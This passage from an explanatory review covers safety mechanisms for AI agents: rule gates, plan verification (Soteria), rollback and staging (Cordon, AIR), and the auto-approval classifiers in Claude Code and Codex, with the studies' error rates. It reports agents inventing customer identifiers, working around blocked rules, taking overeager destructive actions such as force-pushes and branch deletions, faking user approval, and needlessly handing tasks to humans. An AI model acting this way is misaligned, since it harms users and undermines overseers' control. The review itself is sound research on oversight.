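An operator can often get most of the benefit by rewriting the policy. If the confirmation can come first, the gate can enforce "no payment without an earlier confirmation". If it must come afterwards, the gate can refuse a second payment until the agent has confirmed the first, which leaves at most one payment unconfirmed. Alternatively, the scaffold can send the confirmation itself.

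The proof also assumes that the gate's information is correct. The assistant's third policy forbids emailing personal information to anyone who isn't on an approved list. Code can check the list, but deciding whether a text contains personal information requires judgement, usually by a model that makes mistakes. The proof then no longer guarantees that the gate will stop every violation, and catching more violations usually means blocking more legitimate emails.

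Checking the rules themselves can also be impossible. If a rule language has sufficiently flexible counters, no program can determine in every case whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Ray describes a restricted language in which a program can always determine this. The language still covers spending caps, identity checks before access and bans after revocation, which would probably be enough for most operators.

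### Missing rules, unreadable facts and unclear intentions

Somebody has to foresee an unintended action before a rule can forbid it. τ²-bench makes this fairly easy because it comes with a written policy. Even so, *Soteria* (2026), which describes a system that verifies an agent's plans, reports spending a few hours writing rules for each benchmark, then having to correct some and add others while auditing the results. LeanGuard's proofs show that the software applies the rules, not that the rules are right.

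Fixed rules are especially hard to write for coding agents because they can type almost anything into a command line, whereas an airline agent has a few tools with clear effects. To stop the PocketOS deletion, a check would have had to recognise that a particular curl request to Railway deletes a volume.

The alternative is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. Sankar and colleagues tried this on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents, by letting agents read data but not change it. The success rate of attacks through malicious requests fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely involve changing data, agents did as well as before. Default blocking therefore suits an agent with a narrow job much better than a general assistant. It also can't prevent harm from the agent's reply itself, such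 as bad medical advice, because the reply doesn't involve a tool call.

A gate can use only facts that it can read and trust. The database shows whether a fare is refundable, but the customer's agreement to a change may be recorded only in the conversation. Agent-C includes a tool that the agent calls to record the user's approval, but an agent that called it without asking the user would presumably satisfy the rule. LeanGuard doesn't rely on the agent to report approval. In its tests, a separate model read the conversation and simulated the customer's confirmation, sometimes incorrectly. The problem is worse for rules that depend on a long history, because every entry in the record has to be reliable.

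The user's intention is the hardest fact for a gate to check. In the "old branches" case, a gate can detect that a branch is on the shared server, but not whether the user meant to include it. The rule must therefore block every such deletion, allow every one or ask each time. Asking each time is fine for deleting a production database, because people rarely do it and can tolerate the delay. But developers delete branches all the time, and if the agent asked about each one, many developers would soon approve without looking.

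## How can an agent still finish its task after an action is blocked or goes wrong?

A gate that blocks a bad action leaves the user's task unfinished. The agent may find a permitted way to do the job, repeat the same attempt until it runs out of steps, or give up. Stopping partway can be worse than never starting. For example, if an airline agent cancels a customer's old flight and a gate then blocks the new booking, the customer has no flight.

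### Blocked actions on τ-bench

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that a checking model intercepted up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and without breaking a rule. The review suggests that a blocked agent looks for another unsafe way to reach the same goal.

The figures come from *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small open-weight models on τ-bench's customer service tasks. In the strictest version, a verifier checked each proposed action against the company's rules. If it rejected an action, it gave a reason and the agent revised the action. After three rejections in a row, the software let the last proposal through.

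| Model | Tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed, verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed safely, verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B | Airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B | Retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% |

Blocking can't explain why so few tasks ended safely, because the rate was at least as low without a verifier. The original results don't show that enforcement reduces safe success, although Dantas and colleagues summarise them that way.

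Many of the violations were invented identifiers. In one retail task, a customer was reluctant to share personal details, so the agent searched for a "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and completed the task with the account it found. This agent had no verifier, so it wasn't reacting to a block. The verifier also seems to have missed most such cases. With gpt-oss-20b on retail tasks, it intercepted 94.1% of the rule-breaking proposals, but 93.7% of all runs contained an invented identifier. Either the verifier overlooked these identifiers or the later audit applied a stricter standard.

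Being blocked did not in itself reduce completion much. Agents completed 18.7% of the runs in which the verifier rejected something, compared with 21.3% of runs with no rejections or tool errors. Completion was lower in runs with tool errors but no rejections, at 13.1%, and lowest in runs with both, at 7.7%. These figures include unsafe completions. Evidence on recovery from safety rejections is limited. After these rejections, gpt-oss-20b succeeded in about a third of 25 airline cases and in none of three retail cases.

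More retries would probably not have helped. Only 28 runs reached three rejections in a row, the verifier returned the same reason each time, and one of the 28 succeeded. The extra planning and checking also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the finding as very low, partly because nobody has replicated it. In the experiment, two weak models rarely finished these tasks cleanly, whether or not anything blocked them. It provides little evidence about more capable agents.

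### Checking a plan before the first action

An agent is more likely to recover from a block if it already has a permitted way to continue. *Soteria* describes a system that makes the agent write a plan and checks it against the rules before any tool runs.

The operator first needs rules that a program can read. A model drafts them from the company's written policy and the descriptions of its tools, and a person corrects the draft. Each tool also gets a contract, which states what must be true before a call and what the tool guarantees afterwards. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and guarantee a confirmation number. One airline rule says that the agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the customer hasn't already flown part of it:

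∀t: cancellation of booking b at t ⇒ ∃t′ < t: flown-flight check of b at t′, with result "none flown".

Suppose a customer asks to cancel booking RES123, and the policy also requires that the booking be no more than 24 hours old. The model writes a plan as a set of states, with conditions (guards) that determine which state comes next:

```
LOOKUP:       read the booking, go to CHECK_AGE
CHECK_AGE:    work out the hours since booking, go to CHECK_RULES
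CHECK_RULES:  if hours <= 24, go to DO_CANCEL
              otherwise, go to NOT_PERMITTED
DO_CANCEL:    cancel the booking, go to DONE
```

This plan never checks whether any flights have already been flown. The verifier uses Dafny, a tool for proving that programs are correct, to follow every path through the plan and log the calls on each one. The path to DONE includes a cancellation without this check, so the verifier rejects the plan. The model gets an error naming the broken rule and has up to eight retries to repair the plan.

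The verifier also confirms that each call satisfies its tool's contract and that the plan can't get stuck. The two conditions at CHECK_RULES cover a booking of any age. If the second one were "more than 48 hours", a booking made 30 hours ago would meet neither condition, so the verifier would reject the plan.

A model may still write a plan that isn't fully correct, or depart from a correct one during the run. Soteria therefore adds a monitor that can see the run's history and block calls. If the agent tries to cancel RES123 without checking for flown flights, the monitor blocks the call and prompts the agent to do that check first. The agent does the check and tries again, and the cancellation goes through.

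Throughout the run, the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. Once it learns that a booking is 26 hours old, the branch leading to cancellation disappears. If an action is blocked, the agent can look for another branch among those that remain. The plan is normally just guidance, so the agent can also look up a second booking if the customer asks. A strict mode permits only the steps in the plan and would block that lookup.

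Planning also helps with rules that require a later action, which a gate can't enforce by blocking. If a rule requires the agent to read a file back after writing it, the verifier can reject any plan that omits this step. The agent might still skip the step, and the system would detect this only when it checks for unmet obligations at the end.

### Results on 207 tasks

The researchers tested Soteria on 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, the benchmark of long tasks with many tools. They compared it with an unguarded agent and three other methods: AgentSpec, a second system that checks rules during the run, and a model that judges each call. The table shows the share of tasks completed without a violation. "Best other" is the highest score among the four alternatives.

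| Model | Airline, best other | Airline, Soteria | Retail, best other | Retail, Soteria | Toolathlon, best other | Toolathlon, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% | 60.0% | 20.2% | 35.1% | 2.3% | 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 45.6% | 2.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 70.0% | 31.6% | 56.1% | 4.7% | 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% | 88.0% | 46.5% | 90.4% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

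Agents using Soteria broke no specification with any model. As with Agent-C, this is true by design, because the researchers scored the runs against the same specifications that the monitor enforces. That scoring also lowers the other methods' results.

Raw completion is a fairer test because the benchmark's own checks determine it, so circular scoring can't explain gains on this measure. Opus completed 64.0% of airline tasks without a guardrail and 88.0% with Soteria. On retail tasks, its completion rate rose from 53.5% to 90.4%. Soteria's advantage is less clear for GPT-5.4-mini, which completed 60.0% of airline tasks with either Soteria or AgentSpec. The researchers later ran that comparison five times, allowing Soteria fewer planning retries. Soteria averaged 50.8% violation-free success and AgentSpec averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

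Soteria helps agents that are too cautious as well as agents that are blocked, and much of the retail gain came from the cautious ones. Without guardrails, Opus made the required change in 57% of the tasks that needed one, and it handed 23 tasks to a human. In one of these, it made 11 calls to look up the customer, the order and the products, then transferred the customer instead of making the exchange. With a plan that specified the exchange, it completed the task.

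On Toolathlon, Opus completed eight tasks instead of 13 (18.6%, down from 30.2%), but it completed all eight without violations, compared with five before (11.6%). Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the operator needs the rules. One rule requires the agent to read every file back after writing it, so an agent that writes a correct file without rereading it breaks the rule. An operator who doesn't care about that check has lost five completed tasks. The paper's claim that safety and usefulness "need not be traded off" is too strong for this benchmark.

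Soteria more than doubled the cost of an airline task with Opus, from about $0.32 to $0.80, because the model writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. Allowing for failures, each violation-free success cost about $0.61 without guardrails and $0.90 with Soteria. On Toolathlon, where each task needs only one plan, the average cost fell from $0.97 to $0.43.

### Which parts of Soteria help

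The researchers also added the parts of the system one at a time on the airline tasks. "Clean" means completed without a violation.

| Configuration | GPT-5.4-mini, completed | GPT-5.4-mini, clean | Gemini 3 Flash, completed | Gemini 3 Flash, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverified plan | 54% | 44% | 58% | 32% |
| With verification | 56% | 46% | 56% | 32% |
| With reusable sub-plans | 54% | 50% | 62% | 38% |
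| With the monitor | 60% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

Verification alone barely helped. Reusable sub-plans, such as a procedure for refunds, helped somewhat more, partly because they made correct plans easier to write. With them, 65 of 68 plans passed the verifier, compared with 38 of 60 without them.

The monitor made the largest difference. Gemini completed 62% of the tasks both with and without it, but all the completions with the monitor were clean. This suggests blocked agents usually found a permitted way to finish, unlike the small models in *The Verifier Tax*. Many blocks were probably easy to recover from because the agent had only skipped a check, and the monitor's feedback identified which one.

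However, the researchers never tested the monitor without a plan, so we can't tell how much the plan helps after a block. This use of the plan is the most original part of the system. AgentSpec comes closest to a monitor without a plan, but it let some violations through.

Two other features of the study may favour Soteria. The researchers revised the rules while auditing the results, so the rules partly reflect hindsight about these tasks. The verifier also depends on the tool contracts being accurate. The run stops if a tool returns something its contract rules out, but there would be no warning if a contract left out a side effect.

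The specifications also depend on how someone reads the policy. In one task, an unguarded agent upgraded a booking to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The researchers call this a forbidden workaround, but the benchmark gave the run full credit. The benchmark compares final databases, so its reference solution presumably includes the upgrade.

### Actions that can't be undone

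Sometimes the bad action has already happened, and what the agent can do then depends on whether anyone can reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five classes:

| Class | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Reading a database record |
| Restorable | The agent can put everything back exactly | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
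| Compensable | A further action gets acceptably close, at a known cost | Creating a database table, then removing it |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person or an open-ended effort | Changing someone's access rights |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or make up for the effect | Sending a message to an outsider |

An agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if someone recorded that state in full, the agent can write it back without help, and nobody outside has seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a sent message from the server, for example, doesn't restore the earlier state if the recipient has already read it.

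The researchers classified 536 tools that agents can use through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. By their draft labels, about 62% of the tools change nothing, and 115 of the 203 that do (57%) make irreversible changes. When Sufi reviewed a sample with AI assistance, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the draft and most of the others were higher, so the draft labels may overstate how much an operator can undo.

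A tool's name doesn't always show whether its action can be undone. Waghmare and Sufi closed a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box. Reopening the tab restored the text in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Text in a richer editor was lost in all three browsers. An operator therefore has to test recovery in the software the agent will use.

### Restoring, reversing and staging changes

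The simplest way to recover is to save a checkpoint before the agent acts and return to it if something goes wrong. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own state, such as its context, from the state of the world. Restoring the agent's context to a point before it made a payment doesn't return the money, and may lead to a second payment because the agent no longer has a record of the first. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, describes such duplicated actions as a serious failure. Only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any way to roll back.

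Retrying an action that seems to have failed can repeat its effects. In an example from *UndoBench* (2026), a benchmark of 36 workflows with injected faults, a tool call charges a customer's account but returns an error. The agent can't tell whether the charge went through, so it tries again and charges the customer twice. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that lets the server recognise a repeated request and ignore it.

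Restoring a checkpoint can also destroy good work. In a test by Waghmare and Sufi, an agent edited a file, and someone else later edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved beforehand removed both edits. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, removed only the agent's edit. If both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged so that a person could resolve the conflict. PocketOS had a similar problem on a larger scale, because its three-month-old copy lacked every booking made after it was saved.

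An agent can reverse its own actions one by one, starting with the latest, instead of restoring everything. If it has booked a flight and a hotel but can't get a car, it cancels the hotel and then the flight. *POLAR* (2026) describes two systems that work this way. SagaLLM has a model write a compensating action for each step in advance. STRATUS records executed actions in a stack, and an undo agent reverses them if a severity score indicates that it should. Compensation can be imperfect because the hotel may charge a cancellation fee, and the model may write a compensating action that is wrong.

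It is often better to delay an agent's changes until it has finished. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) applies this idea from databases to agents, whose changes reach the outside world only after a check. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system. When the agent edits or deletes files, Cordon makes the changes in a shadow copy, which the agent sees as the real folder. Cordon holds messages and other external actions in an outbox. At the end of the task, it checks everything together, then either applies the file changes and releases the outbox or discards both.

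Checking the whole task can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single call. For example, an agent investigating an outage reads a log that contains a password-like key, summarises the log and drafts a message to colleagues. Each step is routine, but together they could leak the key. Cordon records which earlier results each result came from, so it can hold the message back even if the summary no longer contains the exact key. It can also count the deletions waiting in the shadow copy and discard them if a cleanup would remove too many files.

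Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. Its developers built the workflows around the kinds of risk it checks for, so it may do less well on other risks. It didn't reduce success on small samples of ordinary tasks.

The rollback results are more convincing. In 15 trials of scripted failures, Cordon undid the damage in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. A standard Git restore left a median of 73 file differences, and the task could not continue in any trial. A more thorough Git cleanup worked in 12 trials but failed to restore file permissions in the other three.

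Cordon can only roll back changes it controls. Once it releases a message from the outbox, it can record what happened but can't take the message back. Staging also doesn't suit tasks in which the agent needs an answer before it can continue. If the agent has to email a supplier and act on the reply, the email can't wait until the end. An operator could split such a task at the email and check the first part before the email goes out.

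### Cleaning up after an incident

If a harmful change does take effect, the agent itself may be able to limit the damage. *AIR* (Agent Incident Response; Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) uses rules that describe an incident and how to respond to it. In one example, after the agent runs code, it checks whether a sensitive file has been copied to an unprotected folder. If so, the agent must delete the copy and confirm that no others remain. AIR then has the agent write a new rule that blocks similar plans in future.

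The researchers tested AIR with GPT-5 on tasks designed to cause harm. With hand-written rules, agents repaired the situation in 134 of 143 incidents in a simulated household and 43 of 47 in a web browser. Coding agents did so in all 122 incidents where the researchers considered repair possible, out of 567 coding incidents in total. The rest involved actions such as deleting files or posting them online, which AIR could only try to prevent from happening again.

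AIR raised no false alarms on 85 harmless tasks, though the browser agent completed only eight of its 35. The checks made harmless tasks about 40% slower. A model could also write the rules, but some of its instructions were impossible to carry out, such as restoring a file when no copy of it existed.

AIR doesn't finish the user's task. After the cleanup, it tells the agent to stop because the task is already compromised. An operator would have to restart the task, and the new rule might block the agent's earlier approach. If it does, the agent needs another route, which a plan like Soteria's provides.

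### Learned fallback actions

Stopping isn't always safe. A self-driving car that doesn't steer will still hit the obstacle ahead of it. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues train a small separate model, ReGuard, to replace dangerous actions with safer ones. The same guard can protect different agents without changing their models.

ReGuard estimates how close the agent will come to failure if it does its best from now on. Let m be the margin of safety at each moment, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. The value of a situation is

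V = max over strategies (min over time of m).

If V is negative, failure is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates V for each action the agent proposes and intervenes if the estimate is zero or below.

A shopping example shows why looking ahead is necessary. An agent has a cart of seven items worth $469.89 and a budget of $50, and it can remove only five items before checkout. One agent began by removing items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. The third removal made failure certain, because at least two items had to stay and the two cheapest left cost $34.00 and $16.99, or $50.99 together. A monitor that judged each removal separately would have missed this, since each one lowered the total. ReGuard chose five removals that brought the total down to $40.94.

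ReGuard met the budget from seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. In a driving simulator, ReGuard completed 77.3% of trips safely, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the same role. A monitor that only raised an alarm had the fewest crashes, because the simulation ended at the alarm, but it didn't increase the number of trips that reached their destination. ReGuard overestimated its own ability to recover, and recognised only 56% of the actions that led to failure.

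Training such a guard requires a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action, and a company's customers and production systems are harder to simulate than a shopping cart. ReGuard also learns only one definition of failure at a time. For most office agents, a fixed fallback is more practical, such as saving an email as a draft when a gate blocks the agent from sending it.

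## Can a person or a second model tell which actions were intended?

Checking whether the user intended an action takes judgement, so a gate can't do it. Coding agents have usually left this to the user by pausing before a risky action and asking for permission. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced a second model that can decide instead.

### Why approval prompts wear out

In its manual mode, Claude Code shows the user a command and waits for approval before running it. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users approved 93% of these prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives a figure of 97%. Anthropic attributes the high approval rate to approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many prompts stop looking closely at them.

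Users' efforts to avoid permission prompts are better evidence of carelessness than a high approval rate, because most commands are harmless. Even OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which doesn't get tired, approves about 99% of the requests it receives. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some shell commands automatically. Many of these rules covered every command beginning with "python", which allows almost anything, since a Python program can delete files or contact servers. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI also allowed all Python commands.

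The prompts also give people little information about what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line.

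*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions this way more often than those who didn't. This may mean that warnings alone don't help, or that heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve actions more quickly.

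### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of Claude Code's prompts with an action classifier. Anthropic released it in March 2026 and made it the default on most individual and team plans in August. Each action goes through up to four steps:

1. Read-only actions, and actions that the user's own rules allow, run immediately. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, such as the one for all Python commands.
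2. Most edits to files in the project folder also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
3. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. Its first stage outputs a single yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the first stage blocks the action, a second stage examines the same information again and reasons before deciding. An action that fails here doesn't run.

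This keeps costs down because most actions pass the first stage, and the second stage can reuse nearly all the text the first processed.

In the version Anthropic described in March, the classifier saw the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own messages or the output of its tools. Leaving out the agent's messages prevents them from swaying the classifier toward a bad decision, for instance with a claim that the user had already agreed. Leaving out tool output prevents instructions hidden in a file or web page from reaching the classifier.

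The classifier did worse on overeager actions when Anthropic also gave it the agent's messages and tool output. With tool calls alone, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. The chosen design also has a limitation. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't distinguish an ID the agent found in a list from one it made up.

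The classifier now also receives the project's standing instructions, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks whether there is any and passes the result to the classifier.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. A wrong block therefore usually adds one attempt and doesn't end the task.

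### A request to clean up old branches

Suppose a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", as in the case from Anthropic's internal log. The agent lists the branches, selects those that match a pattern and asks to run a shell command that would delete them from the shared server. The command goes to the classifier because it is neither a read-only action nor a file edit.

The command matches a default rule against deleting remote branches, which Willison (2026) reproduced at the launch in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, so the first stage should flag it. The second stage checks whether an exception applies and then whether the user authorised the deletion. The classifier should block the command because the deletion is destructive and the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the local branches. The agent can then show the user which branches it proposes to delete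 and ask for confirmation.

Under the current rules, the user's answer counts as approval only if it names both the action and what makes it dangerous. "You can delete branches" would probably not be enough, but an answer that names the branches on the shared server should be. That answer covers only that deletion unless the user makes it a standing approval.

A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it. But the classifier rereads it from the conversation each time, so the prohibition can be lost when the scaffold replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule (a gate) for anything that must never happen.

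### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic's March tests used 10,000 ordinary tool calls by its employees and 52 real overeager actions. The 52 came from sessions where an employee rejected the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

| Classifier | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes most false blocks, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage caught. The 17% miss rate is about nine actions out of only 52 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also contains only actions that somebody noticed, so it may underrepresent subtle ones.

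In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. In one example, the user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes). The agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the shared history, although the user hadn't asked for that. In other cases, the classifier treated the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission for the new one.

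The scope of consent is hard to judge because users usually state a goal without saying how to reach it. An agent asked to fix a failing test has to edit files that the user never mentioned. A classifier that required explicit permission for every step would block ordinary work, so it has to estimate, often from a few words, what the user would have said about a step they may never have considered. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions and found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

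The value of these error rates depends on how common dangerous actions are. Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are dangerous and 99,900 are safe, so the classifier

- correctly blocks about 83 dangerous actions (83% of 100),
- misses about 17, and
- wrongly blocks about 400 safe ones (0.4% of 99,900).

The classifier wrongly blocks just 0.4% of safe actions, yet only about one in six of its blocks is correct. The first stage alone would catch about ten more dangerous actions but wrongly block nearly 8,500 safe ones. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, the classifier would make about eight correct blocks and still make 400 false ones in every 100,000 actions.

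This makes it hard to judge the classifier by how often it blocks something. In August, Anthropic cited the payroll company Gusto, where about 10% of sessions included a block, as evidence that the classifier was effective. But a session of 25 harmless actions has a 1 − 0.996^25 ≈ 10% chance of at least one false block, so false blocks alone could account for Gusto's figure.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

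In August, Anthropic published a study comparing the classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved it. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same ones.

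The published figures are detailed enough to show how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both a person and the classifier to approve each command would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. People working like this would have been a poor backup, since they caught just 5% of what the classifier missed.

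Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue may explain the decline, but it can't explain why they approved about 83% of the dangerous commands near the start. They may never have been reading the prompts closely.

This comparison has several limitations. Anthropic commissioned the study and has a commercial interest in auto mode. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a developer protecting a live database might check more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas real mistakes often involve actions that would be fine in another context. Anthropic gave no false-alarm rates for the study, and a tester who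 rejected every prompt would have scored 100%.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that automatic review is better than constant human approval, but points out that 11% of the commands still got past the classifier. Willison would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

People did much better in a smaller independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, purchases and similar tasks. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. The published results imply that people who approved each action blocked roughly 60% of these seven, compared with about 54% when a model reviewed the actions.

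The studies' different conditions may help explain why Yan's results differ from Anthropic's. Yan's participants practised on examples first and faced only 18 prompts, which described the actions in plain language. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants had good reason to stay alert. A developer who sees one dangerous command among hundreds of routine ones has much less reason to. The 13.6% is therefore better evidence about routine approval of shell commands than about human judgement in general.

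### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database.

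Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. If users follow this advice, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm even if the approval method makes no difference. The model that graded the harm may also have misjudged what users wanted, which is the same problem the classifier has.

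The comparison also leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. Suppose, for illustration, that the safety systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 30 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Serious harm would then occur in 0.63 of every 1,000 manual sessions (6.3% of 10) and 0.72 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions (2.4% of 30), so auto mode would be slightly worse. Without the real flagging rates, we can't tell which mode had less harm per session. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode would be much more convincing.

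### Independent tests of auto mode

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode in April on 128 requests, most of them ambiguous, to delete branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove old files. In each case, the environment contained both targets the user had authorised and similar ones the agent had to leave alone.

The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them were unsafe. Auto mode allowed 115 of the 142, or 81.0%. Fifty-one of the allowed actions were edits to files in the project folder, which the classifier didn't review. Often the agent couldn't find the proper command and edited a file that recorded the system's state instead. The classifier allowed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. The agent completed 29.7% of tasks safely without auto mode and 32.8%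 with it.

In this test, auto mode allowed 17 of 22 unsafe actions in branch cleanups, although Anthropic presents the branch cleanup as a case that auto mode blocks. Ji and colleagues observed that the classifier tended to flag bulk deletions but rarely stopped the deletion of one specific branch that belonged to someone else. This makes sense because the classifier doesn't receive the output of earlier commands, which may be the only place a branch's owner appears.

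As Ji and colleagues emphasise, the 81.0% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which makes mistakes far more likely than in ordinary work. They also tested an early version of auto mode, and a Claude model judged which actions were unsafe, although it agreed with a human on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Auto mode's results depended heavily on the kind of task. It allowed 53.1% of the unsafe actions when the task was cancelling jobs and 92.9% when it was removing old files.

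A classifier can also fail because a command's text doesn't reveal its effects. For example, "make clean && make" usually deletes temporary build files and rebuilds a program. But a file in the project determines what the command deletes, and a badly written one could remove the source code. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sandbox. Caper records which files the command changed, which credentials it read and which servers it tried to contact, then gives a summary to a model that approves or rejects the command. If the model rejects it, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

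The researchers compared Caper with auto mode in Claude Code on two benchmarks, using the same agent and the same approving model for both. The first benchmark, SABER, has 682 tasks in which the obvious approach causes harm. The second has 102 dangerous tasks in which a harmless-looking command runs a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each is paired with a harmless task that has the same request and command.

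| | Auto mode | Caper in Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| SABER: harmful outcome | 14.8% | 10.0% |
| SABER: completed safely | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| Hidden harm: harmful outcome | 62.7% | 6.9% |
| Hidden harm: completed safely | 7.8% | 40.2% |
| Harmless twins blocked | 3.9% | 2.0% |

In a simpler scaffold with no approval step, the agent caused harm in 19.7% of SABER tasks and 71.6% of hidden-harm tasks, so auto mode's protection was modest on both. However, the approving model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, so the results are evidence about auto mode's design, not about the classifier that Anthropic's customers use. About 40% of SABER's tasks involve planted instructions, so the benchmark doesn't test only overeager behaviour.

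Showing the approving model a command's effects helped most by reducing false alarms. In the simpler scaffold, the model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the summary and 1.0% with it. When the model had to predict the effects from the code, it prevented harm at least as well but still blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Caper added about half a second to each approved command and little to the cost.

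Caper can't undo effects outside its sandbox, so the sandbox has no network access during the trial run. At PocketOS, Caper would have recorded that the agent tried to contact Railway, but not that the request would delete the production volume. The approving model would still have had to infer that from the command.

### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies more on a sandbox than Claude Code's auto mode does. In its standard setting, the agent can read files, edit the project folder and run local commands, but it must ask permission for anything else, such as network access. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a second agent that can answer these requests on the user's behalf.

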